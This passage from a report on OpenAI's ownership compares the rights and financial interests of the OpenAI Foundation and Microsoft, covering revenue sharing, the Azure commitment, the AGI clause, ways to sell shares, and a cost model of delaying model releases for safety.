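- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.
- Vélez and Vince lead the banks Nubank and BNY, which are both customers.
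- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. Microsoft is another partner in that fund.

Directors' ties to OpenAI's customers make it harder to rely on their detachment, and the Group's board itself decides which of its members count as independent. A director who runs a customer does not necessarily want faster releases, though, since a bank, for example, has good reasons to want reliable models. The attorneys general required annual training for the shared directors on their separate duties. The Group's own compliance chief provides this training with outside lawyers.

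The overlap also affects the balance of power between the Foundation and Microsoft. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the Foundation's directors put the company first, the Class N shares mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Foundation's control would then keep Microsoft from running OpenAI but would not make OpenAI any more cautious. Whether the Foundation's control has a greater effect depends on how its eleven directors vote.

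The table below compares the two holders' rights as of late 2026.

| Subject | Foundation | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing Group directors | Sole power, with no minimum stake | None |
| Removing Group directors | Can act alone at any time | Can vote with others; needs two-thirds, and at most a third of the board can go in 12 months |
| Presence on the Group's board | Nine shared directors and two non-voting observers | No known seat or observer |
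| Holding back a model | Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | None |
| Selling the Group or changing its mission | Written approval required | No known veto |
| Changes that harm its own shares | Written approval required for changes that single out Class N | Probably a class vote |
| Prices, fundraising and other ordinary business | Only by replacing directors | Only through its contracts |
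| Information and resources | Board papers through the committee's chair; free staff, models and services | Regular financial information; any further rights are not public |
| Suing over the directors' balancing duty | Yes | Yes |
| Who holds it to account | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Its own shareholders |

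## What does Microsoft gain from OpenAI besides its shares?

Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI, collects 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, has a license to its technology until 2032 and sells products built on its models. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about twice the $11.9 billion it had invested in the company since 2019. The Foundation has no known income of this kind.

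Both shareholders want OpenAI's share price to rise, but their interests conflict when OpenAI negotiates what to pay Microsoft. A high price for computing, for example, earns Microsoft money at the Foundation's expense.

### How much OpenAI pays Microsoft

US accounting rules treat OpenAI as a "related party" of Microsoft because Microsoft uses the equity method for its stake, so Microsoft has to disclose its sales to OpenAI. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), reports $24.1 billion in such sales, about 7 percent of Microsoft's revenue for the year. This figure includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments.

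Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is growing quickly. In the quarter to September 2026, it was $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to the quarterly filing cited in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That is two-thirds more than in an average quarter of the previous year. It is also more than Microsoft earned that quarter from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface devices. For the year to June, Microsoft reported that no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue.

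OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026 and reportedly $7.2 billion at the end of September. The September figure equals about 66 days of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI at that quarter's rate, while Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days. Either OpenAI pays a little late or its purchases rose steeply toward the end of the quarter. The debt makes Microsoft a creditor as well as a shareholder, and a failing company has to pay its creditors first.

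OpenAI accounts for most of what Microsoft calls its AI business. *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (Neowin, 2026) reports that Microsoft put the annual revenue of that business at more than $37 billion, based on sales in early 2026. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) relays an estimate that about 70 percent of that revenue comes from OpenAI. The published figures roughly support this, since $24.1 billion is 65 percent of $37 billion.

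Microsoft does not disclose its profit on these sales. It also does not disclose how much of the money is revenue share, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026). The split matters because Microsoft earns the revenue share at almost no cost, but has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity to supply computing.

As a rough example, suppose OpenAI's own sales were $10 billion in a quarter. Microsoft's revenue share would be $2 billion, so about $8 billion of the $10 billion Microsoft received from OpenAI would be for computing. Microsoft's cloud business as a whole keeps 66 percent of its revenue after direct costs. At that margin, Microsoft would earn $5.3 billion on the computing and $7.3 billion in total, before research and other overheads. At half that margin, the total would be $4.6 billion.

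The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, or even below it. Microsoft's cloud business includes office software subscriptions, which are cheap to run and so raise its overall margin. Microsoft attributes the recent fall in that margin partly to investment in AI equipment. A customer as large as OpenAI can also usually negotiate a discount.

### The $250 billion Azure commitment

OpenAI trains and runs many of its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*). Even if all of OpenAI's payments had been for Azure, they would have made up less than a quarter of that revenue.

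Until October 2025, Microsoft had a right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI had to offer it new business before going to another provider. Microsoft gave up this right at the recapitalization, when OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Neither company has published a schedule for these purchases. At $10 billion a quarter, they would take more than six years, even if all of that money counted toward the commitment. The purchases were still planned in October 2026, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

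Microsoft relies on OpenAI for much of its cloud order book. At the end of 2025, it had $625 billion of cloud orders still to deliver, 45 percent of them from OpenAI, according to Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. OpenAI's orders were worth about $281 billion, more than twice the value of Microsoft's stake in the company at the time.

The value of these orders depends on OpenAI's ability to pay for them, and Microsoft has to spend before it is paid. As of June 2026, it had signed $329 billion of leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun. It does not disclose how much of this capacity is for OpenAI. If OpenAI bought less than it promised, Microsoft could rent the capacity to other customers, but a slump that hurt OpenAI would probably reduce their demand too. The Azure contract gives Microsoft income that does not depend on OpenAI's share price,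 but it also increases what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI failed.

OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Azure. In the summer of 2025, it arranged to use Google's cloud. In February 2026, it named Amazon as the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for teams of AI agents. Amazon also said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Foley writes that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

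### The revenue share and its cap

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft receives this share even when OpenAI makes a loss, because it is based on sales rather than profit. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI a revenue share as well.

Under the April 2026 amendment, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced in identical words, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves, up to a total limit that neither company has published.

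It is hard to tell who got the better deal. The cap saves OpenAI money only if 20 percent of its sales would have exceeded the cap by 2030. In exchange, Microsoft no longer has to worry that the payments will stop early, and it keeps more of its own sales.

Revenue-share payments affect the two shareholders very differently. Suppose a change in terms makes the Group pay Microsoft an extra $1 billion, and the Group's value falls by the same amount:

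- Microsoft receives $1 billion and loses about $250 million on its 25 percent stake, so it gains $750 million before tax.
- The Foundation loses about $240 million on its 24 percent stake and receives nothing.

The result is the same if Microsoft charges an extra $1 billion for the same computing. If the cap saves the Group $10 billion by 2030, it is worth about $2.4 billion to the Foundation and costs Microsoft about $7.5 billion.

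The payments also give Microsoft more reason than the Foundation to favor unprofitable growth. If OpenAI cuts its prices and sells much more at a loss, Microsoft sells more computing and collects its 20 percent, at least until the revenue share reaches its cap. The Foundation benefits only if investors believe that the growth will eventually pay off.

### The license to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft can use OpenAI's models in its own products without asking permission for each one. Under the October 2025 terms, its rights cover the models' architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the code for running and adapting the models. Microsoft can therefore run the models in its own data centers and modify them. On its earnings call for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft said it had used OpenAI's technology to make Researcher, a tool in its Copilot assistant, faster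 and more accurate, and that this work had reduced its costs.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI features to programs such as Word and Excel, had more than 30 million paid users by June 2026, according to Huamani. Microsoft does not publish Copilot's revenue, but it credits Copilot with part of the growth in revenue per user in its business office software, which brought in $102 billion that year. This money comes from Microsoft's own customers, so it is not part of the $24.1 billion from OpenAI.

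These products also compete with OpenAI's. When a company buys Copilot instead of a business subscription to ChatGPT, OpenAI loses a sale and the Foundation's shares lose a little value. Microsoft bears some of that loss through its own shares and its revenue share, but it keeps the income from Copilot.

The license originally ran until 2030, the end of the contract that Microsoft (2025) summarized in January. In October 2025 the companies extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032 but excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were due to end earlier, in 2030 or when OpenAI reached AGI, whichever came first. "Research" means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems. It includes models intended only for internal use, so Microsoft's longer-lasting rights are to what OpenAI releases.

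Until April 2026, the license was also exclusive. OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build software on its models, was available only through Azure, so a business that wanted those models from its cloud provider had to be a Microsoft customer. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any provider, but must still release them first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them. The change helps the Foundation because the Group can reach more customers. Microsoft also gains from those sales through its shares and revenue share, but Azure has lost an important advantage over Amazon and Google.

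### How the AGI clause worked

The AGI clause limited what Microsoft would receive if OpenAI built AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. The license would not cover AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI.

OpenAI's usual definition of AGI was too vague for a commercial contract. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test in 2023, according to a press report quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion.

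This test made the clause much weaker than it sounds, because Microsoft could lose its rights to future technology only once OpenAI's systems were capable of earning investors their full return. The test still left room for argument, since a system can be capable of generating $100 billion long before it does. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely.

The October 2025 agreement added a check on OpenAI's decision. The process would have been as follows:

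1. OpenAI declares that it has built AGI.
2. An independent panel of experts decides whether the declaration is correct.
3. If the panel agrees, OpenAI's revenue-share payments stop, Microsoft's license and Azure's API rights are no longer exclusive, and Microsoft loses its rights to OpenAI's research.
4. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails".

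The panel existed because both companies had money at stake. Declaring AGI would have saved OpenAI a fifth of its revenue, and the Foundation would have benefited through its stake. Microsoft had an incentive to argue that even very capable systems were not yet AGI. The companies did not name the panel's members or describe how it would judge a declaration. In February 2026 they said that the definition of AGI and the process had not changed.

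Two months later, the April amendment removed most of the clause's effect. The revenue share no longer depends on AGI, and Microsoft no longer has any exclusivity that a declaration of AGI could end. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and Foley reads the amendment the same way. The panel could still have a minor role, because AGI was also supposed to end Microsoft's research rights and certain limits on how it uses OpenAI's technology, and the April announcement doesn't mention either.

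The table below compares the three versions of the contract.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | API only on Azure; Microsoft had first refusal on computing | License and API exclusive until AGI; no right of first refusal | License not exclusive; products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
| Length of license | Until 2030, excluding AGI | Models and products until 2032, including after AGI; research until AGI or 2030 | Models and products until 2032; research not mentioned |
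| Revenue share | 20% to Microsoft; Microsoft also paid a share to OpenAI | Until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | 20% to Microsoft through 2030; nothing to OpenAI |
| Cap on revenue share | None announced | None announced | Yes; amount not published |
| Azure commitment | Amount not published | Additional $250 billion | Not mentioned; still planned in October 2026 |
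| AGI clause | OpenAI alone decides; AGI is outside the license | Panel must confirm; ends exclusivity and the revenue share | No effect on either |

### Microsoft's hedges against OpenAI

Microsoft has prepared in case OpenAI falls behind or becomes less cooperative. In November 2025 it invested $5 billion in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic in turn promised to buy $30 billion of Azure services, according to IT之家.

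Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in OpenAI in the quarter to June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft beats Q4 outlook with revenues up 18%* (2026). IT之家 reported a $600 million write-down on OpenAI in the same quarter, but this appears to be a mistake, because Microsoft (2026) reported a net profit of $35.8 billion including OpenAI and $35.3 billion without it, so OpenAI added about $500 million.

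The larger gain on Anthropic does not show that it was the better investment. Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, so its accounts reflect OpenAI's book value. Its share of Anthropic is probably too small for that method, in which case its accounts reflect the prices investors pay for Anthropic's shares.

Microsoft also develops its own models under the name MAI. By spring 2026 it was using them to generate images in Bing and PowerPoint and had begun selling them to business customers. It reported that a new transcription model did 67 percent more work per chip. These models can replace some of what Microsoft gets from OpenAI, but image and transcription models are far from a full substitute for OpenAI's most capable models.

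The contract once barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI is declared, it must stay within limits on computing power. The companies set those limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so Microsoft probably has plenty of room.

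In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars helping Mistral, a French AI developer, expand its infrastructure, as 陆 reported in *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元* (2026). A month earlier, Nadella had argued that companies should avoid relying on a handful of leading models.

These hedges work best if customers leave OpenAI for a competitor. Microsoft would lose money on its OpenAI shares but could earn some of it back from its Anthropic stake, from Anthropic's payments for computing and from Copilot, which could use other companies' models. The protection is partial, since Anthropic's Azure commitment is about an eighth the size of OpenAI's. The hedges would help little in a general AI slump, when Anthropic, Mistral and Azure would probably all do badly at once.

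### What the Foundation has in comparison

The Foundation's financial interest in OpenAI is its shares and its warrant for more. The companies' announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 give it no part of the revenue share, no license fees and no payment from the Azure contract. Like any charity, it can accept donations and earn interest on its cash, but nothing published suggests these are large compared with its stake.

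The Foundation's right to free staff, models and services from the Group could be valuable, but the Foundation cannot use these to fund a hospital or a research grant, and they depend on the Group's survival, as its shares do. To get large amounts of cash, the Foundation needs to sell shares or receive dividends. It also has no known investment in a competitor that would gain if OpenAI lost customers.

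The Foundation has some influence over what Microsoft earns from OpenAI apart from its shares, because it appoints the directors who oversee the Group's contracts. It has a clear financial reason to want low computing prices and a low cap on the revenue share, and the savings could go to its charitable work. But the Foundation's own directors may not all push equally hard for these terms, since Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is Microsoft's partner in a data center fund.

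Microsoft's gains and the Foundation's would differ most if OpenAI's sales kept growing while its share price stayed flat. Microsoft would still collect its revenue share, up to the cap, and would sell more computing, but the Foundation would have no more money for grants than before.

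## How could the Foundation or Microsoft sell its shares?

No public record shows either the Foundation or Microsoft selling shares in the Group. Both could probably sell modest amounts to private buyers today if OpenAI agreed, and much more after the Group lists on a stock market, which OpenAI now expects to happen in the first half of 2027. Both stakes are so large that selling all of either one would probably take years.

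### Selling before a listing

Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so a holder has to find a buyer. The holder usually also needs the company's permission. OpenAI warned in 2025 that transfer restrictions apply to all of its equity and that it would not recognize a sale made without its written consent. It has not published the terms that apply to Microsoft or the Foundation. Many private companies also have a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its existing investors buy the shares before an outsider can. Whether such a right covers these two stakes is not public.

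If Microsoft needs consent, the Group's directors could block a sale to a buyer they disliked, such as a competitor. The Foundation would get consent more easily, since it appoints those directors and most of them also sit on its board.

| Route | How it works | Foundation | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender offer | The company lets chosen holders sell at a set price for a few weeks | Possible if OpenAI includes it | Possible if OpenAI includes it |
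| Private sale | The holder negotiates with one or more investors | Possible, probably with OpenAI's consent | Possible, probably with OpenAI's consent |
| Buyback | The Group buys its own shares with its own cash | Unlikely while the Group loses money | Unlikely while the Group loses money |
| Stock market | The holder sells in the listing itself or afterward | Possible, with limits on speed | Possible, perhaps with limits on speed |

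Employees have been the main sellers so far. Current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares in a tender offer in October 2025. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Investors can sell too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* that Thrive, one of OpenAI's largest venture capital backers, was quietly selling part of its stake.

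A large private sale would compete with OpenAI's own fundraising, because money that investors spend on existing shares goes to the seller, not the Group. The Group could use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to press estimates relayed in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to refuse or limit large sales until it has raised what it needs.

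### Where the planned listing stands

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It disclosed the filing because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley are the banks involved, according to Dina's *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026).

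The planned date of OpenAI's IPO has moved several times. By the end of June, Altman was considering a delay to 2027 to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if its growth held up (*OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, Dina, 2026). OpenAI then turned to private investors, who offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

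In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, so it lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time. It had received about $11 billion by early November, according to Radar Digital. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* gives the same targets, and both reports say the listing has been delayed to the first half of 2027.

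If OpenAI completes this round and the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, the Foundation's stake will be about 21.9 percent, worth $274 billion, and Microsoft's about 22.8 percent, worth $285 billion. Investors' reluctance to put in even $20 billion at that price suggests that neither holder could sell anything close to its whole stake for those amounts.

Because the draft S-1 is confidential, OpenAI has not published which classes of shares it would list, how many votes they would carry or how long existing holders would have to wait before selling. US rules require a company to make its S-1 public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so these terms should appear well before any trading begins.

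### How quickly could they sell after a listing?

Neither holder could sell all its shares at once through a listing. Existing shareholders in a newly listed company usually sign a lock-up, a promise to the banks managing the listing not to sell for a fixed period, most often 180 days. If the Group listed in June 2027 on those terms, the Foundation and Microsoft could not sell freely until about December. They could sell earlier only if the banks included some of their shares in the listing or released them from the lock-up.

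US securities rules also limit sales by "affiliates", meaning holders that control the company or are under common control with it. In any three months, an affiliate can sell up to 1 percent of the outstanding shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is larger. The Foundation is clearly an affiliate. Microsoft might argue that it is not, because it has no board seat, but the size of its stake could still make it one. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, 1 percent is $12.5 billion. A holder with 22 percent of the shares would need five and a half years to sell out at 1 percent a quarter. It could sell faster by registering a large sale with the regulator.

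Both holders would also have to avoid trading on inside information. Nine of the Foundation's directors sit on the Group's board and know about unreleased models and unpublished results. Microsoft receives financial information as a shareholder and knows how much computing power OpenAI is using. Both would probably sell shortly after quarterly results or under a schedule fixed in advance.

The market may not be deep enough for a quick exit. Anthropic's listing in November 2026, which the Associated Press called the biggest ever, initially offered about $81 billion of shares. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would be worth three and a half times that. Buyers would also wonder why a partner that knows OpenAI so well wanted to leave, and would probably pay less.

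If either shareholder's sales lowered OpenAI's share price, the other's stake would also lose value. A 10 percent fall caused by Microsoft's selling, for example, would reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by about $27 billion. Each therefore has some interest in how the other sells, and they may eventually want to coordinate.

### What a sale would cost Microsoft

Microsoft would have to pay tax on almost everything it received. US companies pay federal tax of 21 percent on capital gains, and Microsoft had invested only $11.9 billion by June 2026. If it could sell the whole stake for $285 billion, its gain would be about $273 billion and the federal tax about $57 billion, leaving $228 billion before any state taxes. These figures are rough because Microsoft's cost for tax purposes may differ from the amount it invested. The capped-profit company it invested in may have passed some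 of its losses on to investors for tax purposes, which would lower that cost and increase the tax.

US law generally taxes a company that distributes shares as if it had sold them, so Microsoft would not avoid the tax by giving its OpenAI shares to its own shareholders. Keeping the shares postpones the tax indefinitely, which gives Microsoft a reason to hold them even if it thinks they are somewhat overpriced. For example, if it expected the price to fall by 10 percent, it might still prefer to wait rather than pay tax of about 20 percent now, unless it planned to sell soon anyway.

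A partial sale could also make Microsoft's reported profits more volatile. Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake using the equity method, which normally applies to holdings of 20 percent or more. Selling about three percentage points after the current round would take it below that level. Microsoft might then have to report its remaining stake at market value, although its contracts with OpenAI could still give it enough influence to justify the equity method. If a stake worth about $250 billion were reported at market value, a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's share price would cut Microsoft's pre-tax profit for the quarter by $25 billion. Microsoft's net profit in the quarter to June 2026 was about $36 billion.

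### Why the Foundation needs to sell or borrow

The Foundation is very rich but has had little cash. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It is unclear how it paid for the several hundred million dollars of grants that 凤凰网 reported for 2026. Donations are likely to fall far short of the initial $25 billion it has promised for health research and AI resilience.

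Some foundations fund their grants with dividends from a company they control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and makes large, predictable grants every year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends soon because, unlike Novo Nordisk, it is losing money. Its operating loss was about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of paying staff in shares.

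The Foundation could borrow against its shares instead of selling them. A loan would let it make grants now and still benefit from any later rise in the share price. But it would have to pay interest, and if the price fell sharply, lenders could demand early repayment or seize shares. The Foundation would then have to give up shares when their price was low. Borrowing therefore works best for small amounts or for a short period before the listing.

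To raise $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation, the Foundation would have to sell 2 percent of the Group, or about an eleventh of its stake, and would keep nearly 20 percent. As a charity, it would generally pay no tax on the gain, so it could spend the full $25 billion. Microsoft would keep about $20 billion after tax from a sale of the same size.

The Foundation would keep its control if it sold ordinary shares, because that control comes from its separate Class N shares. It would lose some votes on removing directors, but it could still choose their replacements. The main drawback would be missing later gains. The Foundation has not published a timetable for selling, and an early sale looks wise only if the grants it funds do enough good in the meantime or if OpenAI's shares later do worse than expected.

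### Public charity or private foundation?

US tax law treats the OpenAI Foundation as a public charity, despite its name. Some commentators suggested that the recapitalization had turned it into a private foundation, a category meant mainly for charities that depend on one family, company or fortune. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Aprill's paper for UCLA's nonprofit law program, explains why it is still a public charity.

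Private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, but public charities do not have to, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Five percent of the $167 billion in the Foundation's tax filing would be more than $8 billion a year, compared with the roughly $41 million it gave away in 2025. If it were a private foundation, it would probably have to start selling shares on a large scale.

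It would also have to reduce its holding in the Group. A private foundation generally cannot own more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, and must count its insiders' shares toward that limit, according to a copy of US tax guidance on Longterm Wiki. The limit rises to 35 percent if an unrelated party controls the company, but that would not help a foundation that controls the company itself. Holdings of up to 2 percent are always allowed. A foundation that breaks the rule pays a tax of 10 percent of the value of its excess holdings, then 200 percent if it still does not sell them.

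OpenAI's current structure would be very hard to keep if the Foundation lost its status as a public charity, because the Foundation would then have to hold less than 20 percent of the voting stock. Tax regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and at OpenAI the Class N shares carry that power. The Foundation might therefore count as owning all of the voting stock. If so, it would have to give up control, as well as sell the few percentage points needed to bring its overall stake below 20 percent.

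How the Foundation gets its cash could affect its status as a public charity. Many charities qualify as public by showing that enough of their support over five years comes from the public. Dividends count as support from other sources, which makes the test harder to pass, while gains from selling shares are left out of the calculation. If the Foundation relies on this test, selling shares would put its status at less risk than taking large dividends.

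### The attorneys general and the Hershey case

The Foundation does not appear to need to give advance notice of an ordinary share sale under the terms that the California Attorney General negotiated. Those terms require 21 days' notice of changes such as a transfer of control or a weakening of Class N rights. The Delaware Department of Justice says that Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but selling a few percent of the Group for cash is unlikely to count as one. Either official could still object under general charity law if the Foundation sold for too little or favored insiders. A sale back to the Group would need particular care because the same nine people would sit on both boards.

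Selling control would be very different, as the trustees of the Milton Hershey School, a Pennsylvania school for children from poor families, found in 2002. The school's trust owned about 31 percent of the Hershey chocolate company and had 77 percent of the votes. More than half of the trust's money was in the company, and that July the trustees announced that they were considering a sale to spread their investments. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

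Employees and local residents protested because they feared a buyer would close factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. The court granted a temporary injunction in early September. About two weeks later the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the plan. The share price fell back to $65.

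The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. In their view, the attorney general had made the charity poorer to protect people it was not set up to serve. Pennsylvania's legislature sided with Fisher and passed a law requiring charities in this position to notify the attorney general before giving up control of a company. The trust still controls Hershey but has since sold smaller blocks of shares, some of them to the company itself.

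The OpenAI Foundation would probably face even stronger opposition if it tried to sell control. The Hershey trust held the chocolate company as an investment that paid for a school, whereas control of the Group is one of the main ways the Foundation is supposed to carry out its mission. The two attorneys general made keeping that control a central condition of the recapitalization. They may also have local interests in mind, as Fisher did, since California requires notice before OpenAI moves its headquarters out of the state. But the Hershey trust's later sales suggest that a charity can sell shares gradually without much trouble as long as it keeps control.

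### Can either owner leave OpenAI?

Microsoft could probably sell all its shares and keep its license, its revenue share and OpenAI's Azure orders. The companies' announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 do not make any of these depend on Microsoft remaining a shareholder. But the full contracts are not public, and could contain a clause that lets OpenAI renegotiate or end some rights if Microsoft sells.

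Selling its stake would also give Microsoft more reason to press OpenAI for higher prices in those contracts. With a stake of about 23 percent, Microsoft loses about $230 million through its shares for every extra $1 billion it charges OpenAI. Without the stake, it would keep the whole $1 billion before tax. It would still need OpenAI to survive and pay its bills.

The Foundation can sell its shares, but its 2015 certificate of incorporation permanently dedicates its property, including any proceeds, to charitable purposes. If it dissolved, its remaining assets would have to go to another charity. Its directors could try to change its stated mission, but the attorneys general could go to court to keep existing assets dedicated to the original one.

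The Foundation's control of the Group is slightly less permanent than its mission, because its board could decide to give up the Class N shares and become an ordinary grant-making charity, much as OpenAI proposed in December 2024. It would have to notify California first and would very likely end up in court. As long as the Foundation keeps the Class N shares, its safety committee would still have to decide whether OpenAI's next model was fit for release, even if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares.

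## When would each shareholder want OpenAI to release models faster or slower?

A delay that lowers OpenAI's value costs the Foundation and Microsoft almost the same amount through their shares, so as investors both usually want new models released soon. Their interests differ beyond their shares. A delay may reduce Microsoft's cloud sales and revenue-share payments, although its investments in OpenAI's rivals may gain value. A delay may also advance the Foundation's mission, which Microsoft has no financial reason to value.

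### A simple model of a safety delay

Suppose OpenAI holds back a model for further safety work. The effect on each holder depends on the following quantities:

- **V** is the Group's market value before the delay.
- **d** is the fraction of that value lost because of the delay. It is negative if the delay makes the company more valuable.
- **f** and **m** are the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes.
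- **B** is the benefit to the mission in dollars, meaning the most the Foundation should be willing to pay for the delay.
- **C** is the profit Microsoft loses on cloud sales to OpenAI.
- **R** is the revenue-share income Microsoft loses.
- **H** is any gain on Microsoft's hedges, such as its Anthropic shares.

The net gain or loss to each holder is then:

- Foundation: B − (f × d × V)
- Microsoft: H − (m × d × V) − C − R

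A shareholder should favor the delay if the result for that shareholder is above zero. Because f and m are almost equal, the two shareholders' losses on their shares are also almost equal. Any large disagreement between them must therefore come from B, C, R or H.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a delay lowers the Group's value by 5 percent from $852 billion, or $42.6 billion. The Foundation, with roughly 22.5 percent, would lose about $9.6 billion. Microsoft, with roughly 23.3 percent, would lose about $9.9 billion.

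If the delay also cut Microsoft's $10 billion of quarterly business with OpenAI by 20 percent for one quarter, Microsoft would lose $2 billion of revenue, about 2 percent of the $92.3 billion quarterly total listed in AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

The lost profit is unknown. It could be close to the full $2 billion if Microsoft cannot find other customers for the computing power, because idle data centers cost nearly as much to own as busy ones. If Microsoft can rent them out at a similar price, it loses little beyond the revenue share. It might earn more, since om.co mentions widespread reports that OpenAI pays preferential rates.

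| | Foundation | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on shares | $9.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Lost profit on other business with OpenAI | None | $0 to $2 billion |
| Total loss | $9.6 billion | $9.9 to $11.9 billion |
| Total loss after 21 percent federal tax | $9.6 billion | $7.8 to $9.4 billion |
| Total loss before tax, as a share of the holder's wealth | About 5 percent | 0.3 to 0.4 percent |

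A lower OpenAI share price would cost Microsoft more than the Foundation before tax, but less after tax. Microsoft would owe less tax if it ever sold its shares, whereas the Foundation generally pays no tax on its gains and so would bear its whole loss.

The difference in wealth is much larger. Microsoft is worth about $2.9 trillion, while the Foundation owns almost nothing except its stake in OpenAI. The same delay therefore costs the Foundation a fraction of its wealth at least 12 times as large as the fraction Microsoft loses.

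The Foundation should still accept this delay if B is more than $9.6 billion. If the delay reduced the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, B would exceed that amount as long as preventing the catastrophe was worth more than $9.6 trillion. That is less than a tenth of the world's annual economic output, so a charity with a mission to benefit all of humanity could easily justify the delay. Microsoft's shareholders would receive only a tiny part of that benefit.

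The table below applies the model to five cases.

| Case | Do the two holders' interests agree? | What decides it? |
|---|---|---|
| One model is a month late | Mostly | Whether customers wait |
| OpenAI cuts training compute | Often not | Whether OpenAI rents less from Azure |
| A delay comes just before a listing | Partly | Who needs to sell, and whether the price recovers |
| OpenAI pauses alone, or all developers pause | More in a joint pause | Whether rivals continue |
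| A release risks a severe accident | Only if the accident would cost both holders enough | Who bears the harm |

### Delaying one model by a month

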